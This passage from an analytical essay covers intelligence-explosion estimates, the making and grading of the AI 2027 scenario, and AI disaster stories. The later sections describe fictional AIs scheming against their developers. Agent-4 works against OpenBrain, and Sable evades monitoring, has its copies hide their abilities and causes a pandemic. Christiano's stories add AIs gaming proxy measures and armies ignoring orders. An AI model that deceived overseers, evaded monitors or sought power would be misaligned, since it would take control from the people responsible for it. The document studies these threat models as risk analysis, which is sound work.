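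The explosion can disappear from Davidson's model if extra researchers add almost nothing, because much of the work has to happen in sequence, or if the tasks that AI can't do hold up all the rest. Davidson took his value for the second effect from ordinary industries in which machines partly replace workers, and nobody knows whether it applies to 100 million digital researchers.

### Measuring the returns to research

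Later researchers have tried to measure *a* and *b* from the history of software. They usually report the ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, which is above 1 if progress would speed up after full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates and adds a new one.

| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
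| Image recognition (first study, 2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition (second study, 2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli, 2026) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The first image-recognition estimate comes from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works. Earlier in 2025, Forethought had given a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, with no central estimate. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all the ranges in the table except one include values below 1.

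Chan and colleagues averaged one study's results for three fields of AI and got 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. With these numbers, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace would take five weeks.

The ratio *r* shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If *a* were 0.7 and *b* were 0.5, *r* would still be 1.4, but the same tenfold acceleration would take about 31 months instead of 17. The average of 1.40 for *a* is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's model assumes that *a* is at most 1, which seems more natural because researchers sometimes repeat one another's work.

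Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are rough. The data come from years in which computing power also grew quickly, so some of the apparent software progress may be due to more chips, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements developers make after a model's main training, which would make *r* too low. The study whose estimates they averaged measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Economists have tested the formula on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far slower than a doubling every 4.5 months.

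### Computing power and data

AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. If a company has enough chips for a thousand experiments a week, its millionth AI researcher can help only by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

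Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. In their baseline model, thinking replaces experiments easily enough to allow an intelligence explosion, but not in a second version, which assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest models. Chan and colleagues accept that the second version would rule out an explosion through software alone, but say nobody knows which version is right. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which supports the baseline, though some discoveries work only at a large scale.

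Data may be scarce too. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid the shortage by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones a computer can verify. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar, because a computer can test whether a change made a model better. He thinks an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it would be ten times as fast and would work day and night.

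Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement between Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed, so Davidson thinks that much more efficient learning methods are possible and that AI will probably find them quickly. Reed answers that a lot of the necessary data doesn't exist. He says that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job aloud, AI developers would still need months of recordings, and the first attempt wouldn't work. He expects such obstacles to add several years.

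Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for AI research, because AI companies keep records of their own code and experiments. But he lists research taste and running huge computer clusters among the skills AI would have to learn from experience, and companies may have few records of how their best researchers choose a project.

### Tasks that AI cannot do and work that takes time

If people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI can make the work go at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose two algorithms each account for half the cost of a training process, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is fast at first, but the process can become at most twice as efficient, even if AI cuts that algorithm's cost to nothing. On a chart, this might look like a jump followed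 by a return to the old trend.

AI will probably improve some parts of its own development much faster than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because it can try thousands of ideas cheaply. They think the main training run will be harder to improve, because testing a change on a large model is slow and expensive. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, adds that the more AI agents a company assigns to a problem, the more of their work is wasted or repeated.

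Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest runs. In the worked example with *a* at 1.2, the sixth doubling takes exactly three months, so every later one would have to come faster than a company can train a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this delay the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each new generation improved on the last by a larger factor. Companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained, though it is unclear how far that can go.

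Physical work is slower still. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who test one idea after another. Even a researcher who always picked the best available idea needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. That follows almost directly from the simulation's assumption that intelligence can't make a test faster or reduce the number of necessary tests. The assumption fits waiting for cells to grow, but it fits AI research less well, because a better idea might make a long experiment unnecessary.

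Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs, or helps to build more chips. Each loop has a longer delay than the one before. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, all three together might still be strong enough, and Forethought thinks it very likely that progress would eventually accelerate with all three. A takeoff that had to wait for new factories would probably be slow enough for outsiders to see it coming.

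Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect runaway growth to end eventually. They write in *From AGI to ASI* that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when that would happen to AI. If AI improved a thousandfold before levelling off, the change could still be sudden for the people living through it.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

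Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop already is, without assuming that AI does all the research. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

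Cunningham and colleagues then looked at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is not enough. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

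In the earlier example of improvements that lead to further improvements, the process sustained itself once *k* was above 1. A gain of 9% per point implies a *k* of about 0.56. A loop of that strength would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as new staff and chips could alone, but progress would fade if the company stopped adding them. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a *k* still well below 1.

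Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham's formula gives a shortfall of roughly that size if the engineers' estimate of a 4-times gain is too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains came over the same 16 points, each point added 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

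Naam's main evidence is that AI still needs a lot of help with real research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. He also points out that Anthropic reported no AI research tasks that AI completed entirely by itself. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research work AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Naam's evidence is compatible with this rise and is a good reason to doubt that the loop is already running by itself, but the speed of the rise makes it a weaker guide to 2028.

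The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. They conclude from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but in the two-number model this only means that *b* is above zero, and progress can still accelerate if *a* is larger than *b*.

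Tadepalli also rejects the simple model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much of that work a given chip can do). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more and more tasks.

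Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people did half of the work now, they would do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. It is much less clear whether efficiency is improving fast enough, because its estimated return is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

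In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, and the model does not include the computing power that experiments and training need. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

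### What Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues concluded

Chan and colleagues reviewed much of this evidence in September 2026, a month before Tadepalli's paper came out. They conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They accept Cunningham's finding that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They write that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

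Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they say there is no direct evidence on how much slow training runs would matter. They expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. Even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up other technology much, because laboratories, supply chains and regulators would still need time.

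The paper contains few new measurements. It is notable mainly because people from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research, agreed with outside academics that the attempt could go badly wrong. They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

Those reports would have to be very accurate to give an early warning. In the worked example, the first two doublings take about 11 months if progress is going to explode, 12 if it will stay exponential and 13 if it is going to fade.

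## How do analysts turn a forecast into a dated story?

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. This forecast leaves out most of what a government would want to know, such as which company does it, who finds out and how its rivals respond. Scenario writers fill in these details. They decide what will probably happen in the next few months, treat it as settled, and ask what would follow. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published in April 2025, goes from unreliable AI assistants to superintelligence in under three years.

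### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

The method goes back to a two-day online workshop on "vignettes", or short histories of the future. AI Impacts asked participants to write a plausible history of the coming years, criticise the implausible parts of one another's drafts, and revise their own. Its examples of useful criticism were ordinary questions, such as whether the American government would step in at some point. The organisers also hoped participants would understand their own views better.

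Kokotajlo (2021) wrote his vignette, *What 2026 looks like*, for this workshop. In it he complained that most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it. Real events unfold from past to future, and they aren't arranged to entertain or persuade. Kokotajlo therefore wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if all of that had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted the history to be realistic enough that he knew of no equally detailed one that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, because any story with that much detail is unlikely.

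Writing forwards can also make a story move too fast. Suppose four steps separate today's AI from superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking eighteen. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a one-year story. But the chance that all four steps take three months is one in sixteen, and the median for the whole sequence is 27 months. At least one step will probably be late, and a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will leave that delay out.

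Kokotajlo's own mistakes were mostly in the other direction. Scott Alexander lists them in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than in his story, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. He correctly predicted that models would work through problems in writing before answering, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power per answer, and that companies would pay $100 million for a single training run. He published all this more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

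Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he wrote this praise, but readers can easily check the list of hits and misses. How much credit the method deserves is harder to judge. People remember this vignette because it turned out well, and if enough people write detailed histories, one of them will look impressive by luck. *What 2026 looks like* challenges anyone who later holds its errors against Kokotajlo to produce their own story from 2021 that is just as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair response to people who think they could have done better, but not to those who think nobody can do this reliably.

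The story stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI hired him a year later, and while he worked there he could not speculate as freely in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the rest.

### How the team built AI 2027

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues again wrote forwards, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and other groups and decide how to respond to events. More than a hundred people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and in technical work. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

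The dates come from separate forecasts. One estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming job the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. The team started from METR's time horizons, which by its reading had been doubling every four months since 2024. If the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed at 80% of programming tasks that take a skilled person years. The team then added time to cover the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Each forecaster produced a range of dates, with 2027 among the most likely years.

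Another forecast covers the takeoff after that. For each step, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. If people alone would need five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that is superhuman at all research, and AI makes research twelve times as fast on average, the step takes five months. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap in the story is also five months. Estimating whole distributions also helps prevent the rushed pace that comes from picking the most likely next event. The team describes the pace of 2027 in its story as roughly its median guess.

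*AI 2027*'s choice of year was less typical. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, and the others had later medians. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year and, Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the team added an explanatory note to the top of the page.

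### From months to weeks

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Progress is gradual through the end of 2026. In 2025, its AI agents can order a burrito but make embarrassing mistakes, and few people use them. By the end of 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, and junior programmers are struggling to find work.

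The team describes what happens next with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week, including the time that experiments take, as it would have in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a knowledgeable but scatterbrained assistant | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best experts at running experiments | 3 |
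| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3, organised like a company | 10 |
| August 2027 | An AI that is superhuman at all AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, with 300,000 copies thinking 50 times as fast as people | About 50 |

If each multiplier lasted until the next one in the table, OpenBrain would make more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, including over four years' worth in September. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December.

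The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the team's view. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast. The team also allowed for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers, each working thirty times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 1.5 million working at human speed, but research goes only four times as fast, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments and each additional programmer helps less.

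People inside OpenBrain see AI progress gradually. From January the company updates its newest model daily, and in June some employees just watch the scores rise. The public sees much less. It gets a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July and first hears of Agent-4 in October, when someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. At a multiplier of 50, a company that showed outsiders its work every eleven weeks would reveal about ten years of algorithmic progress each time, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

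According to the leaked memo, Agent-4 seems to be working against OpenBrain. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it and risk losing the company's two-month lead over a Chinese rival. The story then splits into a "race" ending, where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and AI eventually kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, where OpenBrain stops using it and people stay in control.

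### Where the trend lines end

Kokotajlo and his colleagues trust their forecast more through 2026 than after it. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI research would speed itself up, and raised their trend lines to match. They thought the improvement they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

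By October 2027 in the story, the team no longer has a trend to adjust and has to guess the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best people in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Vinge thought a writer should stop at this point or keep the superhuman characters offstage. The team continued because a story that ended with "the AI finds a way to win" would have lost much of its value.

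All of this appears in boxes beside the story. The story itself presents the burrito in 2025, the research speed in June 2027 and Agent-4's plans in October with equal certainty, so a reader who skips the boxes could easily give all three the same weight.

### How the scenario has fared

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, gave a favourable early assessment, estimating that reality was about one month behind the scenario. It also noted that the predictions that had come due were the easiest to verify.

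In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their team's story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace in the story, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become about 49, moving the end of the story from December 2027 to the middle of 2029. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's agent struggled to attract users, as predicted, though OpenAI advertised it booking a trip instead of ordering a burrito. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

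The average hides large differences. The team had expected the best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

Because of a drawing mistake, *AI 2027* originally displayed a time-horizon curve that its model hadn't produced. Readers compared real progress with that curve until the team corrected the graph. METR's measurements had moved at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve, which put time horizons well behind schedule, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the actual model, which put them on schedule.

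The scenario did worst on the measure its whole story depends on, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, this "uplift" was only 17% of what the team had predicted. The 65% came mainly from test scores, data centres and other measures that are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. A member of the team replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which suggests that customers find the models useful. Another reply, on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), was that the grading was arguably too harsh. After the scenario was published, a METR study had shown that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the team had assumed. The scenario had therefore started from too high a figure, so uplift was still well below the prediction even after good progress during the year. Both replies are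 reasonable, but the second also means that the team had misjudged the present on its most important measure.

The team's forecasts also changed. In December, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the scenario. It put the full automation of programming three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Guardian*, the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2034. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the forecasters' medians for AI that matches the best experts at nearly all mental work about a year and a half earlier.

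### Behind and ahead at once

METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress changed the outlook in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup to calculate AI's effect. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI was multiplying it by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). They concluded that, if METR's figures are correct, AI's contribution to research is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

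This doesn't contradict the earlier grades, because they measure something else. The 65% and 75% are averages over many measures, including test scores, company valuations and chips, and show how far AI had come since April 2025. The five-month lead is in how much AI is currently speeding up progress at one company. In the nineteen months to November, progress at 75% of the predicted pace would have covered about fourteen months of the story. Reality would then have been about five months behind the story in overall progress, while being five months ahead in how much AI was speeding up progress at that company.

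The current acceleration matters more for what comes next than the progress made so far, because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. But the acceleration is also far less certain, because the evidence comes from METR's heavily redacted study of a single company. In February, AI's influence on research was the scenario's weakest prediction, but nine months later it was the one where actual progress was ahead of the story. Part of that change must come from better information, because the old estimates relied heavily on surveys and on a study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a different measure, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's own safety policy, and thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

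### The forecasts of November 2026

After METR's report, all the forecasters on the team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Zvi.

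The team used several methods to reach these dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
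| Run the team's model many times and keep the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because almost every row relies on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic. If these make Anthropic's progress look faster than it is, most of the dates are wrong for the same reason. The February date is also doubtful because the team kept only the runs that matched METR's figures. Fewer than 4% did, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, and these were naturally runs in which everything happens early. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and his colleagues say they published in a hurry, may have made errors, and haven't worked out why their model was wrong.

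The earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how much these extrapolations depend on where they start. Its authors had begun to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the uplift and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, so the uplift would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen. The evidence he considered ranged from a study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 to a staff survey at Anthropic that averaged 4. With the same doubling time, an uplift of 1.2 would take almost a year to reach 2.

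Zvi, who also thinks AI will probably advance fast, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspected that people had ignored the companies' own statements for months and were now correcting for it, and he worried that some were overcorrecting.

### Objections and the team's answers

The plainest objection to *AI 2027* is that nobody can know details such as the month in which China steals Agent-2 or the number of copies OpenBrain runs. The scenario specifies both, though the team behind it thinks the whole of 2027 could go five times faster or slower. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, Antena 3 reports. Lifland doesn't really dispute that the details are improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goal the scenario's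 AIs develop, and that any specific claim about an AI's goals would be unlikely to be true.

The team answers that vague predictions are worse because nobody can ever show that they were wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their scenario only because it contained figures. This is a good reason to publish exact numbers, as long as readers know that the numbers are there to be checked and that their precision doesn't reflect how much the forecasters know. The mistaken curve shows how easily readers can take such numbers too seriously.

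Naam objects to the extrapolation itself. He credits the team with some stunningly accurate predictions but argues that its time-horizon curve vastly overstates what AI can do with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among the company's own researchers, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

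The odds of success on tasks of two to four hours nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 80% around August 2027, five months after the date by which *AI 2027* has models succeeding that often at tasks that take years. Employees may be handing over harder work as the models improve, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between tasks of a few hours and tasks of several years.

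The team has partly conceded this point. By August 2026 it thought that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any length does. It turned to uplift and revenue instead, so the November forecasts don't depend on the curve Naam criticizes. They do still assume that AI which speeds up research so much will soon be able to do all of it.

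Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, said that for something like *AI 2027* to happen, AI would need far more of the practical skills that a complicated world requires, and that the world has enormous inertia. The team included bottlenecks in research, but Murray was talking about society as a whole. Alexander expected automating the economy to take until about 2029, even in this fast scenario. At the time of Murray's comment, Kokotajlo agreed that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. Ten months later, he thought parts of it were moving faster.

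A story may also persuade people for the wrong reasons, since a vivid account can seem more likely than a vague one even when it is less likely. The team says its goal was accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation. Alexander, who wrote the fun parts, said in his introduction that he hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say exactly where they disagree. Making a forecast feel plausible is a different task from making it accurate.

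Kokotajlo's 2021 complaint about writing backwards from a chosen ending also applies to the slowdown ending. The team wrote the race ending by asking what would happen next. It then wanted a more hopeful ending, so it asked what would most likely leave people in control if the story started from the same point. This may still be the best way to look for a way to avoid the race ending, but it gives readers no reason to think the two endings are about equally likely, and presenting them side by side can suggest that they are.

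To its credit, the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and asked critics to branch off where they think the story goes wrong. For instance, someone who expects bottlenecks to slow progress could branch off in March 2027 and describe how a shortage of chips limits the work of 200,000 copies of Agent-3.

### Gaps that a probability hides

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. Officers play these games to notice practical problems, such as a port that is too small for the ships they have to move, rather than to predict the date of an invasion. The team reports that writing out the whole course of events similarly raised questions they hadn't considered, and sometimes made a possibility seem more or less likely than before.

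One such question is whether people will still be able to read an AI's reasoning. Two forecasters could both give AGI in 2027 a 30% chance and disagree about this without knowing it. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in English. In the story, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words, and the company's safety staff can no longer check what the model is thinking. In a box, the team explains why companies hadn't yet done this and why it might become worthwhile by April 2027. The team adds that the outlook is considerably better if AI is still thinking in fairly honest English when it takes over research.

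Another concerns OpenBrain's promise to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deploying them. For the May 2027 part of the story, the team had to decide whether officials in London know about Agent-3. It concluded that they don't, because OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to customers and is using Agent-3 only inside the company. A real government could look for that loophole in its own agreements now, even if it thinks the story's events are dated ten years too early.

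## How does the pace of progress change a story of disaster?

In stories written to explain AI risk, the pace of progress largely determines who could have prevented the disaster and what they would have had to do. In *AI 2027*, if British officials had insisted on seeing Agent-3 in May 2027, they would have had about five months before the memo leaked. In another story, people lose control of AI in a single night, inside one company, and nobody notices. In a third, they lose it over years, in full public view, and can't agree on what is going wrong.

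### One night in a laboratory

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a story about an AI called Sable. Galvanic, the company that has just trained Sable, runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's way of thinking changes so much in the first hour that Galvanic's monitoring can no longer detect dangerous reasoning. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its restrictions. By morning it has made sure that its later copies will cooperate and hide what they can do. The engineers find a few modest new theorems and are pleased. Days later they release Sable to corporate customers.

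Sable then spends about five months gathering money and influence and sabotaging rival AI projects. It causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. It becomes superintelligent only three years after the night in the laboratory, and everyone is dead soon afterwards.

If Sable was roughly at human level when it started, three years is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's timescale. But people lost control on the first night. More time helps only if someone who could act knows there is a problem, so the three years gave people hardly more chance to prevent the disaster than three weeks would have.

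Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately slowed the story down. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story could have skipped almost straight to superintelligence. They consider this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. The three years are therefore partly a concession to readers and a poor guide to what the two men expect. They present only the ending as a real prediction.

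They compare that prediction to a game against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. It is easy to predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison works if both sides start with the same pieces. A program that starts with only a king can't win, however well it plays. People start with the power stations, factories and armies, so the outcome depends heavily on how many resources an AI can acquire before anyone realises that it is an opponent.

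No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable. The book's website defends this as partly realistic and calls the whole set-up "plausible and easy to write". A second AI of similar ability, at another company, might have exposed Sable or joined it, and either would have made a longer story. As it is, only Galvanic's engineers have a real chance to act, and they would have needed better monitoring before they started the run.

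Sable has some technical features that earlier AIs lack, including a more human-like long-term memory. The video channel AI in Context left several of these out when it retold the story, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. If so, the story doesn't need a discontinuity. Sable could be exactly on trend and still be the first model able to hide what it is doing, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about deception in his argument with Christiano.

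### A whimper and a bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories of disaster, both set in a world that already uses AI widely. It opens by rejecting the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its makers by surprise.

In the first story, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue goals they can measure. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than reducing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI that advises the police could cut reports to 300 by halving burglaries, or by making reporting so tedious that only 300 victims bother. The police chief's chart looks the same in both cases, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever method is easier.

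For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to check without AI, and the AI that checks them also aims at something easy to measure. Voters sense that something is wrong, but their demands for reform are badly targeted. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and intellectuals can't agree on whether things are going well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there may never be a moment when most people recognise that civilisation has gone badly wrong.

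The second story adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training may produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence will behave well to earn trust, and so will score well. These systems make themselves useful, and people put them in charge of more and more. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and a real solution would be expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for that solution.

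In Christiano's scenario, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many AI systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have no more reason to behave as intended. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a few failures, these cause others, and people permanently lose control. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he adds that it could happen quietly. For example, generals might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

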